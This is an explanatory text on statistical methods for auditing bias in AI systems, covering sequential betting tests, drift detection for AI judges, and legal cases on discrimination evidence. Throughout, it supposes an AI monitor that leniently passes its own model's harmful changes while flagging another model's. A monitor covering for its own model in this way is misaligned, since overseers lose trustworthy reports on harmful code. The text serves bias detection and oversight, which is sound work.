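Researchers can check whether there are more significant results than chance would produce, instead of correcting for the number of tests. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs on Trial* with 16 language models acting as criminal judges. They took 1,100 Chinese court documents and varied 65 details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's wealth or the judge's religion. For each detail, they used a regression to estimate its effect on the length of the prison sentence, comparing each document only with other versions of itself.

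This gave 96 comparisons per model. If a model had no biases, about 9.6 of the comparisons should have p-values below 0.1. Hu and colleagues treated the comparisons as 96 tosses of a coin that lands on "significant" 10% of the time, and calculated the probability of at least as many significant results as they observed. GLM 4, for instance, had 27, although the paper's detailed list for that model has 36, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of 27 or more is about 1 in 2 million. At the lowest randomness setting, 14 of 15 models had a significant excess.

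Correlation between the comparisons makes large counts more likely, although the expected count remains 9.6. The regressions allow for correlation within a document, but only for one detail at a time, and the test of the count does not account for it. If the 96 results had an average correlation of 0.05, the probability of 27 or more would be about 3% under a beta-binomial model. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 7%, and the excess would no longer be significant.

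The study does not establish how large the correlation is. Some comparisons share a reference group. For example, "homosexual" and "bisexual" are both compared with "heterosexual", so an odd result for "heterosexual" affects both comparisons. But fewer than 40 pairs of comparisons are related in this way, too few to matter much. The effect of using the same 1,100 documents throughout is harder to assess. Comparing each document with itself removes the effect of its general severity, but not the effect of how sensitive its result is to any change of wording.

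At least eight of GLM 4's comparisons have p-values that round to 0.000, which puts them below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/96, or about 0.0005. The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests are correlated. If the individual regressions are sound, we can therefore still conclude that some of these details affect GLM 4's sentences, although the figure of 1 in 2 million does not hold.

Some of the 27 significant results may reflect the same bias. GLM 4 gave sentences about 5% shorter when the defendant had no savings, and nearly the same reduction when the victim or the defence lawyer had none. All three reductions may be a single response to the mention of having no savings. The number of significant results also depends on statistical power. Hu and colleagues found fewer when they made the models' answers more random, but they acknowledge that the randomness may have hidden the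 biases rather than reduced them.

They also pooled the results of all the models into one test, as if the models were independent. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in ten models and the victim's age in only one, so the models' results are clearly correlated. A bias common to many models is important, but ten models with similar training don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence for it.

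### Biases that cancel between models

Pooling models can also make bias disappear. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, measured how often 24 models refuse requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. They compared versions of the same request with, for example, the nationalities of the two parties exchanged. Their measure uses only the discordant pairs, as McNemar's test does:

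direction = (b − c) / (b + c)

Here b is the number of requests that the model refused only in the first version, and c is the number it refused only in the second. If one model has b = 30 and c = 10, and another has b = 10 and c = 30, their directions are +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero even though both models are biased.

Averaging the absolute values avoids the cancellation but tends to give a positive result even for unbiased models, because an absolute value is never negative and chance rarely produces an exactly even split. For an even number N of discordant pairs, an unbiased model's absolute direction averages C(N, N/2)/2^N, which is 0.375 for four pairs, 0.25 for ten and 0.08 for a hundred. An unbiased model that seldom changes its verdict would therefore look strongly biased. Martorell and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the value expected by chance from each model's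 absolute direction and testing whether the average excess was above zero.

When they swapped countries on the American side with countries on the Chinese side, the excess was 0.14, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.19. To check the method, they also swapped pairs of neutral countries, arbitrarily assigned to the two sides. The excess was −0.004, close to the zero expected if the subtraction works.

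Differences between models cancelled out most clearly for the language of the request. Averaged over models, refusal rates in eight languages differed by at most five percentage points. But individual models refused less often in some languages than in others, and those languages varied widely from model to model. Chance alone would produce some gap between a model's most and least refused languages, so Martorell and colleagues estimated its size by shuffling each model's eight verdicts within every request. The real gap, measured as an odds ratio, was 1.5 to 2 times as large. An auditor who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that language hardly matters for any model.

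Signed averages are still the right way to measure a bias that models share. When power-related requests came from an AI agent instead of a human, between 71% and 76% of the verdicts that changed moved towards refusal, which gave a signed average of 0.42 to 0.53.

The average also depends on each model's weight. Martorell and colleagues repeated some analyses with the models weighted by their share of requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. GPT-5.6 Luna had 40% of the weight, and the effective number of models, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, fell from 24 to 5.3. When they left Luna out, most of the apparent extra refusal of power grabs in Hindi and French disappeared.

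## How can a monitor be tested while it is running?

Auditors can check a monitor for bias while it is in use by applying a sequential test as flags accumulate. Repeating the binomial test every month produces far more false alarms than the chosen threshold should allow. Sequential tests avoid this problem, usually by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

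The split of an unbiased monitor's flags varies by chance as they accumulate, so each additional test increases the risk of wrongly concluding that the monitor is biased. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how fast this risk grows when researchers test accumulating data at regular intervals, and how much stricter the threshold for each test must be to bring the overall risk back to 5%.

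| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm, testing at 0.05 each time | Threshold per look for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

With 1,000 looks the risk of a false positive is 53%, and someone who never stops looking is certain to find a significant result eventually. (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, gives 19% for five looks, but Pocock's table gives that figure for ten.) Ten independent tests would carry a higher risk, 40%, than ten looks at one growing data set, because successive looks share most of their data.

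Pocock's figures assume normally distributed measurements. The exact binomial test is conservative, so its false-alarm rate grows more slowly with repeated testing. According to *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, testing after each of 100 pairs gives a rate of 22.7% with the binomial test and 37.4% with normal data.

If the auditor knows how many looks there will be, Pocock's stricter thresholds are enough. With five looks, the last of them at 100 flags, a split of 39–61 would no longer be significant, and the auditor would need 37–63. In Pocock's example, a lymphoma trial with five analyses, the last p-value was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive.

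A later design by O'Brien and Fleming, which *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* contrasts with Pocock's, sets very strict thresholds early and relaxes them towards the end. It requires only a slightly larger sample. The kidney trial in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* planned three looks, with thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%, and needed 560 patients for 90% power instead of 546. But unlike a trial, which has a planned end, a monitor may run for years.

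### Wald's test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that an inspector can check after every item. It compares two specific hypotheses, for example that 50% of a monitor's false flags fall on the other model's changes and that 60% do. The auditor starts with a ratio of 1. Each false flag on the other model's changes multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each one on the monitor's own model's changes multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The ratio is how many times more probable the flags so far are under a 60–40 split than under an even one.

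For a false-alarm rate α and a power of 1 − β, the auditor stops when the ratio leaves the range between

β / (1 − α) and (1 − β) / α

With α = 5% and a power of 80%, these limits are about 0.21 and 16. The auditor concludes that the monitor is biased if the likelihood ratio rises above 16, and that it is not if the ratio falls below 0.21. By Wald's approximation, the test needs an average of 95 flags if the true split is 60–40 and 66 if it is even. A one-sided binomial test with the same power would need about 160 flags in either case.

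If flags are independent, the test is certain to stop eventually, even when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. For a true split of 55–45, it needs about 106 flags on average. It has no fixed maximum number of flags, though, which makes it awkward to budget for. Manufacturers used the test for quality control during the Second World War, but medical researchers rarely did. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that they avoided it because it would run forever if the truth lay between the hypotheses, which overstates the problem.

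### Betting against fairness

We can also read Wald's ratio as the money of a gambler who thinks the monitor is biased. The gambler starts with 1 and, before each flag, stakes 20% of their current money at even odds that the flag will fall on the other model. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the monitor is fair, wins and losses are equally likely and each bet gains nothing on average, so a large gain is evidence against fairness.

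An auditor who calls the monitor biased once the gambler has 20 will raise a false alarm with a probability of at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Let the gambler stop betting on reaching 20, or after n flags if that comes first. Every bet is fair, and not betting changes nothing, so the average final wealth is still 1.
2. Let q be the probability that the gambler reaches 20 within n flags. In those cases the final wealth is at least 20, and in all others it is at least zero, because nobody can lose more than the stake.
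3. The average is therefore at least 20q. Since it equals 1, q is at most 1/20.
4. This is true for every n, so it also holds for a gambler who never runs out of flags.

The result is *Ville's inequality*, which *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes as a sequential extension of Markov's inequality. The proof still holds if the gambler changes the stake before each flag, as long as each choice uses only past flags.

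After a flags on the other model and b on the monitor's own, the wealth is

1.2^a × 0.8^b

For the 40–60 example, the wealth is 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 7.5, which is short of the required 20. This matches the 7.5 from the earlier comparison of a 40% share with an even one because both numbers are the same ratio of probabilities. If the next 100 flags split the same way, the wealth would be 7.5 × 7.5, or about 56, but the auditor would already have stopped at 20, which a steady 60–40 split reaches after about 150 flags.

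The gambler's wealth depends only on the counts, but when the auditor can stop depends on the order of the flags. Suppose that the first 17 of the 100 flags all fall on the other model. The wealth is then 1.2^17, or about 22, which is above 20, so the auditor can stop. If the gambler had kept betting through all 100 flags, which split 60–40, the wealth would have fallen to 7.5. If the same 100 flags had come in an evenly mixed order, it would never have reached 20. Both outcomes are legitimate because the 5% covers the chance of reaching 20 at any point.

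Independence still matters. If one alarming task by the other model leads to 17 flags in a row, the gambler wins 17 bets on a single event. The gambler can avoid this by betting once per task, on the difference between the authors.

This method works well with paired versions of an item. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains it for pairs of patients, where a pair with equal outcomes leaves the wealth unchanged. If both members of a pair have the same success rate, the bet is fair whatever that rate is, so nobody has to estimate it. In the earlier paired example, where the discordant pairs split 10–30, a 20% stake on each pair would have multiplied the wealth by 1.2^30 × 0.8^10, or about 25, which is enough to stop the test.

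### How much to stake

A gambler who stakes too little wins slowly, while staking too much makes the losses on bad flags exceed the gains on good ones. The best stake is the difference between the two true shares, which is 20% for a 60–40 split. The table gives the number of flags needed to reach 20 if the flags arrive in a steady proportion.

| True split | Stake of 10% | Stake of 20% | Stake of 40% |
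|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 600 | Wealth shrinks | Wealth shrinks |
| 60–40 | 200 | 150 | Wealth shrinks |
| 70–30 | 85 | 50 | 36 |

Nobody knows the true split in advance, so most recent methods start with a small stake and adjust it as evidence comes in. This gives them low power early in the test, which *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) identifies as a weakness of existing strategies. The paper reports that a betting rule with added regularization does better on several real and synthetic problems.

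Even with the ideal stake, continuous checking needs more flags than an ordinary test to reach the same power. If the true split is 60–40, a gambler with a 20% stake has an 80% chance of reaching 20 within about 220 flags, by a standard approximation. The one-sided binomial test needs about 160. But half the time the gambler reaches 20 within about 120 flags, and sooner if the bias is larger. The auditor can also carry on after an inconclusive result, which an ordinary test does not allow. Someone who doesn't know which side the monitor favours can split the starting money between two gamblers, one on each side, which delays detection by about 34 flags.

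### Fairness audits

In 2023 Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, applied the method to models in use, such as one that decides who gets credit. At each step the auditor takes one decision about a member of each group and multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ × (decision for group A − decision for group B)

The stake λ starts at zero, and an algorithm then adjusts it based on past decisions. It can be positive or negative, so a single gambler can bet on either side. Chugg and colleagues proved that for a gap Δ between the groups' rates, the expected time to detection grows no faster than (1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α)), up to a constant factor. Halving the gap therefore requires somewhat more than the fourfold increase in data needed with a fixed sample.

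One study compared testing by betting with permutation tests that an auditor repeats after each new batch of data. Without a correction, the repeated tests were occasionally faster than betting, but only at settings where they raised false alarms for more than half of fair models. With a Bonferroni-style correction, which halves the threshold for every new batch, they were usually slower. Unlike betting, the corrected test also sometimes exceeded its false-alarm limit when the data changed over time, because permutation assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter.

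An auditor may run out of money before the gambler's wealth reaches 20. Chugg and colleagues allow one last step, in which the auditor draws a random number between 0 and 20 and calls the model unfair if the wealth is at least that high. With a final wealth of 7.5, the auditor would find bias 37.5% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate remains at most 5%, but a developer is unlikely to accept a verdict that depended partly on a random draw.

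### Has the model changed?

Regulators can also use betting to check whether a model in use still behaves like the version they approved. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to both versions and scores the two answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network uses differences in the scores so far to set the next bet, so the test can detect a change in the spread of the scores even if their average stays the same.

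They removed the safety training from three small models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the version closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for the others. When both sets of answers came from the same unaltered model, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs. There were only 24 such runs per model, so the proof is better evidence of the false-alarm rate than the experiment is.

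Some change is harmless, so the test has an adjustable tolerance. Richter and colleagues chose one tolerance by measuring how far Llama 3's scores moved when they altered only its sampling settings. The test consistently detected changes beyond that tolerance in all five versions that they had trained on unrelated tasks, such as translation or describing code. When they set the tolerance above one version's true distance, 3 of 24 runs still raised an alarm. They put the probability of this at 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three false alarms. The probability of three or more is nearly 12%, so the result is even less surprising than they suggest.

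For a monitor, the score could be its verdict on a fixed set of changes. The test would then show that the monitor had changed, but not whether it had become more or less biased. The test is also poor at finding rare changes in behavior, such as a response to a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never set off.

### When only complaints arrive

Outsiders often see only the decisions that someone complains about. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, test whether a group's share of the complaints is too large to be explained by its share of the people affected. If a group makes up 10% of loan applicants and the auditor allows its share of complaints to be up to 1.5 times that, the gambler bets that more than 15% of complaints will come from the group. With many groups, each has its own gambler, and the auditor multiplies the wealth threshold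 by the number of groups.

Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination, using 29 groups defined by age and sex. They allowed a factor of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which would have been in late March 2021. A simpler test, whose guarantee is only approximate, identified them after 34 reports, in February.

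They also simulated complaints from 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage. Here, the harm they studied was being refused despite healthy finances.

| Allowed factor | Approximate test | Betting test | Exact test based on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 85 | 638 | 2,002 |
| 1.6 | 886 | 4,157 | 11,755 |

These are the average numbers of complaints before the first alarm when people with healthier finances complained more often. The approximate test was much faster but less reliable. When people with worse finances complained more often and the allowed factor was 1.6, the groups it identified first were on average only 5% more likely than the population to suffer the harm, compared with 71% for the betting test.

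Even a valid test only shows that a group complains more. To conclude that it suffers more harm, the auditor has to assume a limit on how readily its members complain. If a group's complaints per case of harm are at most b times the population's, and its share of complaints is at least β times its share of the population, then

its rate of harm is at least β / b times the average

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group suffers at least 1.4 times the average harm. The complaints contain no information about b. If engineers who use the other model are 50% more likely to complain about a false flag, an unbiased monitor would produce a 60–40 split of complaints.

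### A bias that begins midway

A constant stake works poorly when a monitor starts out fair and becomes biased later. If the first 500 flags split evenly, staking 20% each time reduces the gambler's wealth from 1 to about 0.00004. If the split then changes to 60–40, the gambler would need about 650 more flags to reach 20. An adjustable stake is better because it stays near zero while there is nothing to win. Chugg and colleagues proved that when bias starts late, their method detects it with little delay beyond the wait for the bias to begin.

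Factories have long used *control charts* for this problem. A control chart plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a control limit. In the simplest version, an auditor might plot the other model's share of each week's 100 flags and set the limit at 65, three standard deviations above 50. This chart tests each week separately, so a run of weeks at 60 or 61 would not raise an alarm.

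The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations instead. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes it as taking the largest sum over all possible starting points of the change. In betting terms, the auditor restores the gambler's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below that, so the gambler always has at least 1 to bet when a change begins.

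| Chart | Average flags between false alarms | Average flags to detect a change to 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly share, alarm at 65 of 100 | 57,000 | 560 |
| Cumulative sum, alarm at a wealth of 20 | 1,000 | 115 |
| Cumulative sum, alarm at a wealth of 1,000 | 59,000 | 305 |

The figures for the cumulative sum are approximate. At about the same rate of false alarms, it detects the change in little more than half the time. But Ville's inequality no longer holds with refunds, so a chart that runs for long enough will raise an alarm even if the monitor is fair. An auditor who would use an alarm to accuse a developer should prefer the gambler without refunds. When an alarm is used to decide when to investigate, faster detection is worth an occasional false alarm.

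### Judges that change without notice

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applies betting to AI judges that score a product's answers continuously. If the scores fall, the product may have got worse, or the company that supplies the judge may have changed it. Li sets aside a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored, and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. One gambler bets on a change in the product's scores, and another bets on a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the fixed answers. A worse product can't affect that gap, so only a change in the judge can make the second gambler rich. If both gamblers' winnings reach their thresholds at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the judge.

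When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A change to a stricter scoring prompt was harder to attribute because it also lowered the product's scores. The method attributed that change correctly in 110 of 120 runs on one data set and in all 240 on another. Testing a rolling average at the 5% level after every answer, which Li calls standard industry practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. A calibrated method related to the cumulative sum chart controlled false alarms but detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash only 8% of the time.

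Li also found that when the product got worse on only one topic, a single test pooled across all topics never detected the drop in quality, but separate tests for each topic did. Li replayed existing data sets with one change each, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a product in which several things change at once.

The method detects changes in a judge, but not a bias that was there from the start, because it measures everything against the judge's first scores. For the same reason, it tolerates constant errors in the human scores. To detect growing favouritism, an auditor could include each item twice, under different authors' names, and let the gambler bet on the difference in scores.

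Human labels are expensive. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer of them because it uses prediction-powered inference to compute a lower bound on a model's error rate that is valid at all times. It raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance.

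### When flags decide what people check

Labels from a running monitor can also hide its bias, because people usually check only what it flags. Suppose a monitor runs on one of two models, each of which writes 50 harmful changes, and it catches 20 of its own model's changes and 40 of the other's. The people who check the flags will confirm only those changes, so the monitor's own model will look half as dangerous as the other, and the monitor's leniency will look justified. If the developer then retrains the monitor on these labels, the bias may grow.

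Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, since a test result often determines which patients get a definitive examination. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues studied a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors give high-risk patients early follow-up appointments, which may keep them out of hospital, so a correct warning can look like a mistake. Similarly, if a monitor blocks a dangerous command, nobody sees the damage the command would have done.

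In simulations of the hospital model, a cumulative sum chart that ignored this effect was the fastest method in some settings and one of the slowest in others. Assigning some follow-ups at random removed the bias, but it sped up detection only when the model had become worse for patients whom doctors would otherwise seldom have treated that way.

For a monitor, the equivalent is to check some unflagged changes at random. If people check one in ten, each harmful change they find counts as ten. In the example, they would find about 3 of the 30 harmful changes that the monitor missed from its own model, and about 1 of the 10 it missed from the other. Adding these estimates to the harmful changes the monitor flagged gives 20 + 30 and 40 + 10, the correct total of 50 for each model. Chugg and colleagues build the same weights into their bets. When checks are rarer, a single item can count for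 more, so the stake has to be smaller and the auditor waits longer for an answer.

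## How are these tests used in audits and in law?

American courts treated binomial probabilities as evidence of bias decades before AI monitors existed. Regulators more often use simple ratios. Either calculation takes a few minutes, and most of the argument is about which people or items to count and who chooses them.

### The Texas grand juries

In Texas, a judge appointed three to five commissioners, who picked up to twenty potential grand jurors from the county instead of drawing them by lot. The judge then checked whether those people met the legal requirements. In 1972 a grand jury chosen this way in Hidalgo County indicted Rodrigo Partida for burglary, and a trial jury convicted him. He argued that the county had kept Mexican-Americans like himself off its grand juries.

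In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court compared the commissioners' choices with the census. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over eleven years, or 39%. A footnote sets out the calculation:

expected number = 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688

standard deviation = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

shortfall = (688 − 339) / 12 ≈ 29 standard deviations

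The Court put the probability of such a shortfall below 1 in 10^140. (The exact binomial formula gives about 1 in 10^144.)

The Court wrote that, for large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make the hypothesis of a random drawing "suspect to a social scientist". The 40–60 split of flags has a gap of exactly two standard deviations, the bottom of that range. Three standard deviations correspond to a two-sided p-value of 0.0027.

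The threshold was meant to decide only whether chance could explain the shortfall if the commissioners had drawn names at random from the whole population. Nobody claimed they had, so ruling out a random draw left every other explanation open. The Court therefore treated the number as only part of a *prima facie* case, which is a case strong enough to win if the other side does not answer it. Partida also had to show that Mexican-Americans were a recognisable group whom the law or its officials treated differently, and that the shortfall had lasted for a significant period. The method of selection strengthened his case, because the commissioners had wide discretion and could easily recognise a Spanish surname.

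Texas then had to explain the shortfall. It called the judge who had appointed the commissioners, but not the commissioners, the only people who could say how they had picked the names. The Court said that such a disparity might be explained in another case. Three of the five commissioners were Mexican-American, but the Court refused to presume from this that they were fair, since people can discriminate against their own group.

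The justices in *Castaneda v. Partida* disagreed about the expected number. Chief Justice Burger dissented partly because the majority had calculated it from the whole population instead of the people eligible to serve. Grand jurors had to be literate citizens, for example. The majority replied that Mexican-Americans were still 65% of people aged 25 or over with some schooling, which would make the expected number about 566 and the probability of the observed number less than 1 in 10^50. The majority preferred not to rely on the 65% figure, because no lower court had tested the assumptions behind it.

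Neither side raised the problem of independence. A few commissioners compiled each list together, so the 870 choices carried less information than 870 independent draws. Partida's evidence remains strong even after an extreme correction. In each of the eleven years, the share of Spanish surnames was between 29.7% and 52.5%, far below the 79.1% population share. If each year counts as a single observation, equally likely to fall above or below the population share, the chance of all eleven falling on the same side is 1 in 1,024.

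Smaller counts give weaker evidence of bias. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), another grand jury case, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit noted that the sample for 1977 alone was too small to support "even a marginal inference of discrimination", and considered the years 1971 to 1977 together instead.

### The four-fifths rule

A significance test checks whether chance could explain a gap, but it doesn't measure how large the gap is. To judge size, US employment regulators have used the *four-fifths rule* since 1978. The rule is based on the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called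 the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

The two methods can easily disagree:

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.33 to 1.47 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 | below 1 in 100 billion |

The small employer breaks the four-fifths rule, although its figures are compatible with equal treatment. If a tool tossed a fair coin to decide whether to select each of 20 men and 20 women, the lower selection rate would be less than four-fifths of the higher about 46% of the time. The large employer passes, although chance can't explain its gap of 500 fewer women selected. As with counts of flags, the confidence interval is more informative than either verdict.

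An impact ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. In the example of 40 flags against 60, the monitor's false-flag rates were 8% and 12%, and their ratio of 0.67 would fail the rule. The same monitor passed 92% of its own model's changes and 88% of the other's, and the ratio of those rates, 0.96, would satisfy it. When flags are rare, almost any bias satisfies the rule if the developer reports pass rates instead of flag rates.

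The impact ratio also doesn't show what a tool reacted to. When it is calculated from real applicants, it measures differences in results, which may arise because the applicants themselves differ. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that make decisions about people, reports impact ratios alongside paired tests in which only the applicant's name changes. A changed decision within a pair is evidence about how the agent decides.

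### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary that includes impact ratios. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum impact ratio.

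Few employers seem to have published audits under New York City's AI hiring law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from about 5% of them. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because many employers can decide for themselves that it does not apply to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer who treats a score as one factor among several may therefore be exempt. Nobody can calculate the rate of compliance without knowing how many employers the law covers.

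After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 published audits by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier counted individual ratios rather than audits, and 96% of their 386 ratios were above 0.8. Both results can hold because each report contains many ratios, about 30 on average in the 13 reports Wright and colleagues used. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, a report with 30 of them would contain at least one low ratio 71% of the time. Both a single low ratio in a long table and a high share of passing ratios are therefore weak evidence about whether a tool is biased.

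Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and the auditors left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all *x* missing applicants belonged to one group:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 40 of 100 women and an unknown number of the 50 people who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150. Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.20. In the audits that disclosed how many people had missing demographic data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this method. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst cases. When they assumed that the people with missing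 data resembled the other applicants in race and sex, the share fell to 28%.

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the city examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and three quarters of them never reached the right department. That department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. City & State (2026) reports that the Comptroller also criticized the city for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use.

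There are signs of stricter enforcement. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a department with a larger budget and a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. Even if fully enforced, an audit law would only require an employer to publish a bad ratio, not to act on it. In Illinois, by contrast, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 if the effect is discriminatory, even if unintended, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

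### The Dutch student grants

An auditor can sometimes work around missing group data without learning anyone's background. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a simple scoring rule to identify students who might be improperly receiving a grant, which was higher for students living away from their parents. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, explain that the rule used three factors, giving higher risk scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those living near their parents. It scored more than 350,000 students over the period.

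The rule did not use migration background, and privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. For the first audit, in 2023, the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit therefore obtained group totals from Statistics Netherlands, which holds data on country of birth and origin. The totals showed that the rule had disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background compared with students of Dutch or other European origin. In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced compensation of €61 million.

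Group totals are enough to fill a two-by-two table of groups and risk classifications and calculate the difference between the groups' rates. Chance was not a plausible explanation for the difference in this case because the sample was so large. Holstege and colleagues later examined 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. If a fifth of them belonged to one group and the rule classified 10% of all students as high risk, even a gap of 0.3 percentage points would be statistically significant.

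The auditors could not tell from the totals why the gap arose, so they needed the rule itself. Its only inputs were education, age and distance, so the gap had to come from differences between the groups in those three things. Without the totals, someone reading the rule could only have guessed at the effect of these apparently neutral criteria.

An auditor could have wrongly cleared the rule of bias by using a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test that compared only students with the same education, age and distance. The rule always gave such students the same score, whatever their background, so the test would have found no difference.

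Under European law, a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Courts accept group totals as evidence of the disadvantage. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Spanish pension rule that penalised part-time work, since more than 80% of Spain's part-time workers were women. To justify its rule, DUO would have needed evidence that the three criteria identified improper grants well enough to outweigh the harm. Holstege and colleagues say the rule lacked a justification.

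They also tested a method for when even totals are unavailable. It divides students into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for the cluster whose rate of high-risk classifications differs most from the rest. Because such a search always finds some cluster that stands out, they looked for clusters in one part of the data, tested them in another, and applied a Bonferroni correction. The most disadvantaged cluster contained many vocational students who lived near their parents. This result largely reproduces the scoring rule, because the method grouped students by the characteristics the rule had used. An auditor can use it to see whom the rule burdens, but connecting those students with migration background required the totals from the statistics office.

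### A public employment agency in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) draws on far more detailed records. Its audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency's staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, then choose a shortlist for the employer.

Women were 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not significant. Galdón-Clavell calls this parity and argues that an audit limited to it would have passed the system. However, a difference of 1.7 points can only be non-significant if there were fewer than about 3,300 hires, so the result is also compatible with a modest bias. The shortlists provide many more decisions:

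| Minimum salary of the vacancy | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.44% | 9.53% | 1.01 | 0.47 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.79 | below 0.001 |
| Over €24,000 | 8.12% | 6.74% | 0.83 | below 0.001 |

The gap for the best-paid vacancies satisfies the four-fifths rule but is statistically significant. A regulator who looked only at ratios would investigate the middle pay band and ignore the top one, although the two gaps are similar.

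The gap also narrowed over time, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If the ratio between the groups' rates had stayed the same, the lower overall rate would have narrowed the gap to roughly 3.3 points, so the remaining improvement needs another explanation. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should monitor such figures continuously. The data support this, although her firm, Eticas, sells audits.

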